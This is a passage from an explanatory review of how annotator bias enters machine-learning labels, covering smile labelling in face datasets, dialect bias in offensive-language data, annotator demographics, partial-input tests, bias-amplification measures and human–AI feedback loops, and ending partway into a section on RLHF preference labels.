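| Dataset | Source of photos | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |
| CFD | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
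| AffectNet (labelled by hand) | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |

The gaps in the web datasets are too large to be chance. Sex still helped to predict the label when Chen and Joo controlled for the two movements in a regression. In the same datasets, men were more likely than women to be labelled "angry" for the same movements, and younger people were generally more likely than older people to be labelled "happy". Chen and Joo found no systematic difference by race, but most people in the photos were young and white.

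The laboratory datasets showed no significant bias, perhaps because experts had vetted the photos, but these datasets are small. Among CFD faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, 49% of women and 38% of men were labelled "happy". That gap is about as wide as the ones in the web datasets, but there were too few photos to rule out chance.

The comparison also depends on the program that detects the movements. On 24,600 photos coded by experts, its accuracy for men and women differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a program can be equally accurate for both sexes while missing more smiles on men and wrongly detecting more on women.

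#### Correcting the smiles

Chen and Joo trained a model on ExpW and tested it on CFD photos in which 36.3% of each sex were happy. It classed 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. When they changed some of the training labels so that men and women with the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled happy, the gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5.

Because they considered changing labels intrusive, they also developed a correction that leaves the labels alone. It adds a second penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss. For each set of three photos, $i$ and $j$ show the same muscle movements and $k$ shows different ones:

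$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + \alpha\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between two photos in the model's internal representation, and $\alpha$ is a margin. Suppose photo $i$ shows a smiling man, $j$ a smiling woman and $k$ an unsmiling man. If $d(i,j)$ is 2.0, $d(i,k)$ is 1.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.7. Training reduces this penalty by moving the two smiling faces closer together, even if annotators called only the woman happy.

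Over five runs, the correction reduced the average gap from 5.9 points to 0.6, while the best of four existing methods reduced it to 2.9. With a smaller network and less training data, the correction reduced the gap from 7.9 points to 2.8. It requires a measurement that is less affected by stereotypes than the labels are. Muscle movements provide one for smiles, but nothing comparable exists for offensive language.

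### Dialect and offensive language

Words that sound hostile to an outsider can be harmless in African American English, a group of dialects spoken by many African Americans and some other people. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", an equivalent in African American English, 95%.

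The researchers looked for the same pattern in two widely used collections of labelled tweets, using a program that estimated from a tweet's words how likely it was to be in the dialect. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. A model trained on the first collection classed 46% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, also reported systematic racial bias in models they trained on five sets of tweets.

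These correlations do not prove that annotators were unfair. The creators of the first collection found tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, which may have produced an unusual mix of tweets in each dialect. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that testing this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

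Their experiment provides more direct evidence. Three separate groups of crowdworkers labelled the same 1,351 tweets. The first group saw only the text. The second also saw the tweet's likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The researchers encouraged the third group to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

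| Information given | Could anyone find it offensive? | Is it offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of context significantly reduced "yes" answers to the first question, but only the information about race reduced them for the second. The words had not changed, so many of the original labels must have depended on what annotators assumed about the writer. It is less certain whether the informed labels were better, because some workers may have answered "no" to avoid seeming prejudiced.

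About 75% of these workers were White. Later research suggests that hiring more Black annotators might not have changed the labels much.

### Whether annotators from different groups disagree

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts were in African American English, five were prejudiced against Black people, and five contained swearing but no prejudice. White and Black annotators did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the African American English posts. But with only five such posts and about 80 Black annotators, the study could have missed a small difference.

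Annotators' beliefs were much more closely related to their ratings of the anti-Black posts. The table shows the correlation between each belief and an annotator's average rating of how racist these posts were.

| Belief or attitude | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hate speech harms its targets | 0.53 |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 |
| Offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Racist beliefs, such as denying racial inequality | −0.57 |

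Squaring the last figure shows that racist beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between annotators. Part of this relationship is almost true by definition, since someone who denies that racial inequality exists will naturally see less racism in a post. Annotators' race mattered less. On a five-point scale, Black annotators rated the posts' offensiveness at 3.85 on average and White annotators at 3.59.

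Annotators' beliefs only weakly predicted how they rated posts in African American English. Racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.09 with racism ratings, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, however, conservatives rated posts in the dialect as more offensive and more racist. Many of those posts also contained swearing or slurs, so the two studies are not directly comparable.

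#### Guessing incomes from faces

Stereotypes can influence labels most when annotators can only guess. Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues asked 98 people to estimate strangers' incomes from photos of their faces (*Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning*, 2023). The annotators came in equal numbers from seven ethnic groups, and each judged 14 faces, one for every combination of ethnicity and sex. They also rated each person's warmth, competence, competitiveness and social status. Estimated income rose with perceived status (a correlation of 0.77) and perceived competence (0.54).

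The ethnicity of the person in the photo had a large effect on the estimates. No ethnic group of annotators gave significantly higher estimates overall, but the groups differed in which ethnicities' faces they thought belonged to richer people.

*Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks* (Haliburton, Leusmann et al., 2024) repeated the study with 98 new annotators and photos of people who had stated their own ethnicity. The pictured person's ethnicity again had a large effect. This time, some groups of annotators gave higher estimates overall than others, and the groups did not differ significantly in how they compared the faces. Each study had only 14 annotators per ethnic group, so chance could explain the change.

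The shared reaction to the faces is the more consistent result, but it may partly reflect the particular photos. Each study had only eight faces per ethnic group, so a smart shirt in one photo could raise a group's average.

In the 2024 paper, the researchers also tested a task with little room for stereotypes. They had 210 crowdworkers draw boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in street scenes, and measured how closely the boxes matched the reference ones. Accuracy differed by the workers' ethnicity but not by their sex. The researchers warn against concluding that some ethnic groups are better annotators, and say the source of the difference is unclear. It could come from the workers' country, equipment or experience, which the analysis did not separate from ethnicity.

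#### Ratings from a representative sample

For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected 45,000 annotations from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 of them rated Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Black annotators' ratings were 0.18 points higher than Asian annotators' and about 0.29 points higher than White annotators'. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ significantly.

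When rating the politeness of emails, annotators with degrees gave lower ratings than those who had only finished high school. Background was also related to accuracy in a reading test, where people with graduate degrees scored about six points higher out of 100 than those with a high-school education. Pei and Jurgens suggest that unequal access to education explains some of the differences in that test.

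However, their analysis probably overstates how certain these differences are. It allows for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others. Each person rated about 50 comments, and a strict person's 50 ratings will all tend to be high. Suppose a fifth of the remaining variation comes from such personal tendencies. By the formula for correlated votes, 50 ratings from one person then tell us as much about that person's group as

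$$\frac{50}{1 + 49 \times 0.2} \approx 4.6$$

independent ratings. The margins of error should be about 3.3 times as wide, and none of the reported group differences in offensiveness would be statistically significant. The true share could be smaller or larger than a fifth, but the study needed to estimate it.

#### Shuffling the annotators

Biester, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, used a test that avoids this mistake. They measured how far men's and women's labels differed. They then shuffled the "male" and "female" tags among the annotators up to 10,000 times, keeping each person's labels together, and counted how often the shuffled groups differed by more than the real ones. If this happens often, the original difference could easily be due to chance.

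One study compared how men and women labelled emotion in headlines, similarity between words, positive or negative feeling in text, and whether one statement follows from another. Only one of 11 comparisons showed a significant difference, which was that men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women did. Women agreed with each other no more than they agreed with men.

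The results for headlines are weak evidence either way, because only three men and three women labelled the headlines. The other tasks had hundreds of annotators, so they would probably have revealed a large difference between men and women. Biester and colleagues point out that earlier studies with positive results often concerned racism or hate speech, where the text may attack the annotator's own group. Gender may matter more in those tasks than in judging whether two words are similar.

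### Why group averages say little about individuals

A real difference between groups may not help to predict how a particular person will label a comment. Suppose that, on average, members of group A call 60% of a certain kind of comment offensive, and members of group B call 50% offensive. In both groups, strict members call 90% of these comments offensive and the rest, who are lenient, call 10% offensive. The averages differ because 62.5% of group A is strict, compared with 50% of group B.

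Now someone has to guess the answer of a person drawn from an equal mix of the two groups:

| Information available | Best guess is right |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| The person's group | 55% |
| Whether the person is strict or lenient | 90% |
| Both | 90% |

Without any information about an annotator, the best guess for their label is always "offensive". Knowing their group doesn't improve the guess, because "offensive" is still the best guess for group A, and both labels are equally likely for group B. A few of the annotator's earlier labels would probably reveal whether they are strict, and after that, knowing their group adds nothing.

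The ecological fallacy is the assumption that individuals resemble their group's average. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much group membership helps a model that already learns from individuals' labels. They used toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their model, like that of Davani and colleagues, had a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

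The extra layers made no significant difference. For women's labels, the average F1 was 62.23 out of 100 without them, 62.25 with gender layers, and 62.41 with layers for random groups of annotators. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports a similar result for large language models trained to predict individuals' ratings. Gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve the predictions, while training on a person's own labels improved them by a relatively large margin.

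Despite these results, demographics can still be useful when nothing else is known about a person. In jury learning, a model given only annotators' groups did better than one that made a single prediction for everybody. Orlikowski and colleagues also tested one attribute at a time, so they could have missed effects that appear only when attributes are combined, such as among older women without degrees.

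A difference between two groups of annotators can change a dataset even if it barely helps to predict how an individual will label. In the example above, a majority of nine people drawn at random from group A would call a comment offensive 73% of the time, compared with 50% for group B. Majority voting therefore widens the difference between the groups from 10 points to 23.

### What teams can do about it

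#### A more diverse pool

Changing the mix of annotators has a limited effect on average labels. Suppose group A calls 60% of comments offensive and group B calls 50%. A pool that is 80% group A and 20% group B will call 58% offensive, and an equal mix will call 55% offensive. Diversity matters more when groups differ widely, or when the team reports each group's answers separately. Haliburton and colleagues concluded from the income estimates that diversity does not remove a stereotype all the groups share.

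Race and sex may also be the wrong characteristics to balance. In Sap and colleagues' study of attitudes, annotators' ratings of anti-Black posts were more strongly related to their beliefs than to their race. But choosing annotators for their beliefs means deciding in advance whose views should count. Some teams have recruited crowdworkers for their liberal politics, but researchers have still found bias against African American English in some of the resulting datasets.

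For tasks with correct answers, Haliburton and colleagues recommend a diverse pool of annotators, partly to ensure that it includes the most accurate group. Testing each annotator's accuracy would be a more direct way to find accurate annotators. Their advice to use the same mix of annotators for training and test data is easier to defend. If one group labels the training data and another the test data, a model may appear inaccurate only because the groups disagree.

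A team that wants a balanced pool of annotators has to recruit for it. When the researchers screened crowdworkers for the street-scene task, 64% of respondents were White and 2.4% were South East Asian.

#### Records of who labelled what

Most datasets contain no information about their annotators. Biester and colleagues emailed the researchers who wrote 23 papers about popular datasets, and most of the 16 who replied had neither collected such information nor considered doing so. Without it, nobody can now check whether the labels in those datasets depended on who gave them.

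Demartini and colleagues propose that teams record annotators' backgrounds with the labels, measure any bias, and let users decide how to adjust for it. They argue that when developers quietly remove bias, they substitute their own preferences. Annotators may be willing to share this information, since over 95% of those in Pei and Jurgens's offensiveness task answered the questions about their background. However, such records are sensitive, and a rare combination of age, ethnicity and education could identify an annotator.

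An anonymous number for each annotator carries less risk than demographic data and may be more useful. It lets a team see which labels came from the same person, and work on predicting individual annotators' labels suggests that a person's other labels are more informative than their demographics.

#### More context for annotators

Telling annotators a tweet's likely dialect has the most direct support, because labels changed when researchers varied this information. It is also cheaper than recruiting a new pool of annotators. The main risk is that annotators will excuse real abuse in the dialect. A team could check this by asking speakers of the dialect to judge a sample of the tweets, including some that they consider abusive.

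Context will not help with every stereotype. An annotator who sees a woman's face already knows her sex, and that knowledge distorts the label. Asking annotators which muscles have moved, instead of how she feels, may work better. Chen and Joo believe that such narrow questions draw less attention to the person's sex.

### Separating identity from the wording of the task

These studies are hard to compare because they asked different questions. Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for opinions when they studied attitudes, while other projects give annotators detailed definitions. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, so they might also narrow a gap between groups, but the researchers did not test this.

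A study could test this by recruiting many people from each group and, within each group, randomly giving half an opinion question and half a set of detailed guidelines. Everyone would label the same items in a random order. The researchers could then fit the model

$$Y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_G G_i + \beta_W W_i + \beta_{GW} G_i W_i + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is annotator $i$'s rating of item $j$. $G_i$ is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and $W_i$ is 1 for people with the detailed guidelines. The terms $a_i$ and $b_j$ allow for strict annotators and offensive items, and $e_{ij}$ is random noise.

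The gap between the groups is $\beta_G$ with the opinion question and $\beta_G + \beta_{GW}$ with the guidelines. If $\beta_G$ is 0.3 points and $\beta_{GW}$ is −0.3, the guidelines remove the gap. If $\beta_{GW}$ is close to zero, the groups differ by about the same amount with either wording. Detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many annotators as detecting an overall gap of the same size, so a hundred people would rarely be enough.

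The same study could test for stereotypes about the people in the data with matched items, such as one message written in two dialects. For faces, researchers could edit a photo to change the person's apparent sex while leaving the smile unchanged. Chen and Joo cite an experiment of this kind on a model, which became more likely to detect a smile when researchers removed a beard or added lipstick.

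Researchers can randomly assign the wording of the guidelines, but not the annotators' identities. A gap between groups of annotators that remained under detailed guidelines could therefore come from differences in age, education or beliefs, so researchers would also need to ask annotators about those.

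## Whether models copy, reduce or amplify the bias in their labels

A model trained on biased labels can end up less biased than the labels, equally biased or more biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) shows how much the result depends on the rest of the data. The researchers gave 50 people half a second to look at each set of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers and, for comparison, on three other sets of labels.

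| Training labels | Correct labels | "Sad" labels | Model's accuracy | Model's "sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 50% | 96% | 51% |
| Correct, but with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 53% | 94% | 53% |
| People's answers | 63% | 53% | 66% | 65% |
| Random, with slightly more "sad" | 50% | 53% | 50% | 100% |

The model copied the small bias when the labels were otherwise accurate. When the labels were random, the faces did not help predict them, so the model could do no better than give every set a probability of about 0.53 for "sad". With a threshold of 0.5, the model then labels every set "sad", which amplifies the small bias.

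People's answers fell between these extremes. If people call a cheerful set of faces "happy" 80% of the time, the model learns to answer "happy" and their occasional mistakes disappear. If they call a borderline set "sad" 52% of the time, the model answers "sad" for every similar set. The percentages in the table imply that people correctly labelled 66% of the sad sets and 60% of the happy ones, while the model correctly labelled 81% and 51%. The model was therefore more accurate overall than the people who labelled its data, but also more biased towards answering "sad".

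Models can also reduce a bias that has a consistent direction. For example, Epping and colleagues' networks missed fewer blast cells than the labels they were trained on.

### Guessing the answer from part of the input

Ordinary accuracy scores can hide bias that a model has copied from its labels, because the test labels usually come from the same annotators as the training labels. A partial-input test withholds information the model should need to predict the label. If the model still does well, the rest of the input must contain clues to the label.

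Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested MultiNLI and a similar dataset, SNLI. Crowdworkers had read a sentence and written three more: one definitely true given the first, one possibly true, and one definitely false. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier to predict which of the three types each sentence was, without giving it the original sentence. Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without seeing both, so the classifier should have scored about 35%, the result of always choosing the most common answer. It scored 67% on SNLI, and 54% and 52% on MultiNLI's two test sets.

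The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. To write a true sentence, they often replaced a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". To write one that might be true, they added a reason or purpose. To write a false one, they used words such as "nobody" or described someone active as sleeping. Some of these habits may have come from the guidelines, which gave the sample sentence "Two dogs are running through a field" and followed it with "There are animals outdoors" as a true sentence and one about puppies running "to catch a stick" as a sentence that might be true.

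This result shows that the clues exist, but a model that sees both sentences might not use them. To check, Gururangan and colleagues split the test data into "easy" examples, which the word-based classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93% on SNLI's easy examples and 73% on the hard ones. It probably relied on the clues, although examples without them may also be harder for other reasons. Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. If a team removes every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence is not false.

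#### How researchers use the test now

Those models are long obsolete, but partial-input tests are still common. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) finds examples with strong clues by using a model that sees only the second sentence, then gives those examples less weight in training. The method raised accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 percentage points, but SNLI's test examples contain the same clues, so accuracy on them is a poor measure of the benefit.

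Replacing crowdworkers with language models does not remove the clues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other language models' sentences than on people's, which suggests that different models produce similar clues.

A good score on partial input is harder to interpret with today's models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 large language models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. Sometimes the models used a shallow clue. One model picked "car engine" over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only option not found in a kitchen.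 When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model got the question wrong.

More often, the models used knowledge that the benchmark was meant to test, such as by working out the missing question. When models guessed the question on ARC, their guess matched the real one 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered incorrectly. These findings depend on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal how they reached an answer, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training. Even so, the findings are a good reason not to assume that a question is flawed just because a model can answer it from the options alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, also has three language models answer without the question, but it takes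 into account how they succeed. The distinction matters because language models were slightly less accurate on questions with shortcuts but much more accurate on questions they could answer from the options alone.

### Testing whether a model has learned its annotators

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for habits specific to individual annotators in MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. A few crowdworkers had written most of the multiple-choice questions, and one of them wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

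The researchers first trained BERT with and without a code that identified who had written each example.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Giving the model a code for each example's author helped it answer, although the author's identity should be irrelevant. The gain was small enough to be chance only on CommonsenseQA. A model can also pick up some of this information without the code. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to name the author from the text, it recognised CommonsenseQA's five most prolific authors with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, but its scores on MultiNLI were below 0.5.

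They then tested models on examples by authors whose work was not in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for five groups of new authors was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and accuracy sometimes rose.

New authors might have written harder questions. To check, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific author's examples from the test set into the training set, without changing the training set's size. If difficulty were the only problem, this should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points, so the models had lacked examples of that author's style. On MultiNLI, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because that dataset is much larger and its 380 authors shared the work more evenly.

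Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test data. A team can also follow Haliburton and colleagues' advice to use the same mix of annotators for both by recruiting different people with similar backgrounds. However, separating the annotators reveals only habits that differ between people, not a stereotype they all share.

### Measuring amplification

To find out whether a model exaggerates a pattern, researchers compare its answers with the labels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, did this for gender in photos. For each activity or object $o$ and gender $g$, they calculated a bias score:

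$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of photos that show both. Men did the cooking in 33% of the training photos of cooking, so the scores were 0.33 for men and 0.67 for women. When the trained model labelled new photos, it named a man as the cook only 16% of the time.

Their overall measure averages the change in this score, counting only the gender that is more common for each activity in the training data:

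$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_g \;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|} \left[\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right]$$

Here $b^*$ is the score in the training labels, $\tilde b$ is the score in the model's answers, $|O|$ is the number of activities or objects, and $|G|$ is the number of genders. The average was 0.050 for activities and 0.036 for objects, and was higher where the training data were more unequal.

Zhao and colleagues then adjusted the model's answers as a batch to keep the share of men for each activity close to that in the training data. On test photos, this cut amplification from 0.042 to 0.025 for activities and from 0.040 to 0.021 for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy.

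#### Problems with the first measure

In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found that this measure can get the direction of a bias wrong. Men appear in 71% of all the object photos but only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The measure treats ovens as associated with men because 56% is a majority. The model exaggerated the association with women by naming men even less often in photos with ovens, and the measure counted that as a reduction in bias.

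The measure also combines two kinds of mistake. Men appeared in 70% of the photos labelled with a keyboard, but the model predicted a man in 83% of the photos where it predicted a keyboard. It could have been predicting nonexistent keyboards in photos of men, or classifying women at keyboards as men. The second explanation was correct, because the model predicted keyboards too rarely in photos of men but classified 78% of the people with keyboards as men. Improving its keyboard detection would not have fixed the problem.

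Wang and Russakovsky's own measure keeps the two directions separate. For the influence of a person's group on the predicted task, it is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{A\to T} = \frac{1}{|A||T|}\sum_{a,t}\left[y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at}\right]$$

$$\Delta_{at} = P(\hat T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1) - P(T_t = 1 \mid A_a = 1)$$

$|A|$ and $|T|$ are the numbers of groups and tasks. $\Delta_{at}$ is the rate at which the model predicts task $t$ for group $a$ minus the rate in the labels, and $y_{at}$ is 1 if the group and the task occur together more often than they would by chance, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a set of photos shows equal numbers of women and men, and 75% of the women and 25% of the men are labelled as painting. If a model predicts painting for 90% of the women and 25% of the men, $\Delta$ is 0.15 for women and 0 for men, so the amplification is 0.15/2 = 0.075. If it predicted painting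 for 60% of the women instead, the result would be −0.075, a reduction.

Much of the amplification Zhao and colleagues found may have come from a poorly chosen threshold. Their model for objects identified the person as a man in 75.6% of photos, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold until the model predicted about the right number of men, and amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. This reduced amplification more than Zhao and colleagues' correction had, and it required no retraining.

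A model with zero amplification can still be unfair, because all of these measures treat the labels as correct. If annotators wrongly label 80% of jokes in dialect as attacks and the model does the same, its measured amplification is zero. Wang and Russakovsky also found that amplification can vary considerably between equally accurate training runs, so a single run may be misleading.

### When amplification appears

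Researchers can't easily control how obvious a person's gender is in real photos, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, created artificial groups by inverting some images. The model had to sort the images into two classes, each made up of many kinds of object. In one version, the researchers inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other. A model could therefore get 80% right just by checking for inversion, which is much easier to spot than the kinds of object.

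Amplification was strongest early in training. The model quickly became accurate on images that fitted the pattern but did badly on the exceptions, then improved on those as it learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the model had to detect inversion and the objects were the misleading clue, the model reduced the bias early in training.

In another experiment, they blended two photos into one image. One photo determined the right answer and the other showed the group. The models reduced the bias when the group photo was faint, but amplification began to rise once that photo was the more visible of the two. This is good evidence that bias grows when the group is easier to recognise than the right answer.

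Very small models also amplified the bias most, probably because they could learn little beyond the easy clue. Amplification fell in medium-sized models and rose again in the largest, which could learn both signals and may have used the group to make their predictions more confident. More training data generally reduced amplification, but models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the pattern at all.

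Hall and colleagues suggest choosing a model's settings partly by how much it amplifies bias, but the setting that amplified bias least did not give the highest accuracy. They tested only image tasks with two classes and two groups, so the effect of model size may not carry over to language models. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) reports that larger models were less biased on images of coloured digits.

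### Training on a model's own output

If a model exaggerates a pattern and its output becomes training data, the next model could exaggerate it further. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that generated text over-represents common views and leaves out rare ones, and argues that more of the rare views disappear with each round of training.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this by having a small language model write short biographies and then train on them, for five rounds. The model wrote either by continuing the opening of a real biography or by imitating three complete examples. In each round, training either continued from the latest version of the model or restarted from an earlier one. After each round, the researchers asked the model to identify people's occupations from real biographies and scored the gap between its success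 rates for men and women. A higher score means a bigger gap.

| Method | Before | After round 1 | Highest | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued openings, latest version | 13.2 | 15.8 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Imitated examples, latest version | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Continued openings, restarted | 13.2 | 17.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Imitated examples, restarted | 13.2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

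The gap grew at first under all four methods, but it did not keep growing. In the second row it returned almost to its starting size, while accuracy at identifying occupations fell from 80% to 72%. The usual measure of how well a model predicts text improved throughout the first two rows. The researchers calculated it on each round's training text, so the improvement mostly showed that the model had become better at predicting its own writing. A team that watched only this measure would have missed both the growth in the gap and the loss of accuracy.

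Bias can also fall. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues had another small model write new instructions based on its previous ones for three rounds, without retraining. A bias measure based on the meaning of the text rose from 0.080 to 0.109 when the starting instructions had little gender bias, and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 when they had a lot. The researchers conclude that the text moves towards the model's own level of bias. A simpler count of stereotyped pairs, such as "she" with "nurse", did not support this. It rose from 0.200 to 0.342 with the low-bias instructions and hardly changed with the high-bias ones. Three rounds are also too few to show where either measure would settle.

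There is less evidence about repeated training of large models, but they can copy a bias from machine-made labels. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a study of Bengali social media posts, language models tended to give ambiguous posts the most common label. Small and large models trained on such labels all did well where this default label was common, but failed on categories that people had identified.

### When people learn from the model

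Glickman and Sharot also tested whether a biased model changes the people who use it. They recruited 50 new people, who called 49.9% of the sets of faces "sad" when they worked alone. These people then answered 300 more questions, and after each answer they saw the biased model's and could change their own. Their first answers, given before they saw the model's answer to that question, were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average and 61.4% in the last block. They had evidently learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

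Bias did not significantly increase in another group, which saw answers from people instead of the model. Participants in this group changed their minds in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for those who saw the model's answers. The model's answers were more biased than people's, but participants also seemed to trust the model's more. When the researchers presented the model's answers as a person's, participants' bias still grew, but by less.

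The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. People chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% afterwards. A group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

If these people's judgements became training labels, the next model would start from a larger bias. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that this is already happening, and cites hiring experiments in which people who worked with a moderately biased system adopted its racial preferences almost exactly. But Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on the new users' answers, so they tested only one round of the feedback loop. They also don't know how long the effect lasts.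 In another of their experiments, people who used an accurate program became more accurate, so the same process can also spread good judgement.

### Deciding what a particular model has done

A team can find out whether a model copies, reduces or amplifies the bias in its labels by comparing the model's answers with those labels and with more reliable judgements of the same items. The team must use items the model has not trained on, and should compare each group separately. Suppose careful reviewers find that 20% of a sample of dialect comments are attacks, but annotators labelled 60% as attacks.

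| Comments the model calls attacks | What the model did | Conditions that make this likely |
|---|---|---|
| About 60% | Copied the bias | The text reveals the dialect, and the labels are otherwise consistent |
| Between 20% and 60% | Reduced the bias | The errors are irregular, or the dialect is hard to recognise |
| More than 60% | Amplified the bias | The dialect is easier to recognise than an attack, or the labels contain many random errors |

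The team should also check the model's average probability of "attack". If the average is 60% but the model labels 80% of the comments as attacks, the threshold is exaggerating the bias, and the team may be able to fix this without retraining. If the average is 80%, the problem arose in training. A threshold can also hide a bias. A model that gives harmless comments a probability of 30% in one dialect and 5% in another will label none of them as attacks, but the difference will matter if a site ranks comments for review by these probabilities.

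Without the reviewers' judgements, the team could still detect amplification by comparing the model with its labels, but it could not tell whether a model had copied a bias or learned from accurate labels.

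## Whether choices between chatbot answers show what people want

Companies train chatbots partly on preference labels. Each label records an annotator's choice of the better of two answers to a prompt. There is rarely an answer key for these labels, because "better" can mean more accurate, kinder or clearer. Researchers disagree about how much the choices reflect what people want from a chatbot and how much they reflect the length, tone or order of the answers.

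### From choices to a chatbot

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual training process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three stages. A company first trains a language model to imitate good example answers. It then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices by giving every answer a score. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

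Most reward models turn scores into predicted choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the chance that a person picks A. That chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A leads by one point.

The formula assumes that all annotators judge answers on one shared scale, so a single number per answer is enough. It also assumes that they deviate from this scale randomly and independently. If both assumptions hold, these errors cancel out over many comparisons. If annotators consistently favour some feature, that bias becomes part of the scores.

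Suppose two answers are equally good but one is longer, and people pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when

$$r_{\text{long}} - r_{\text{short}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

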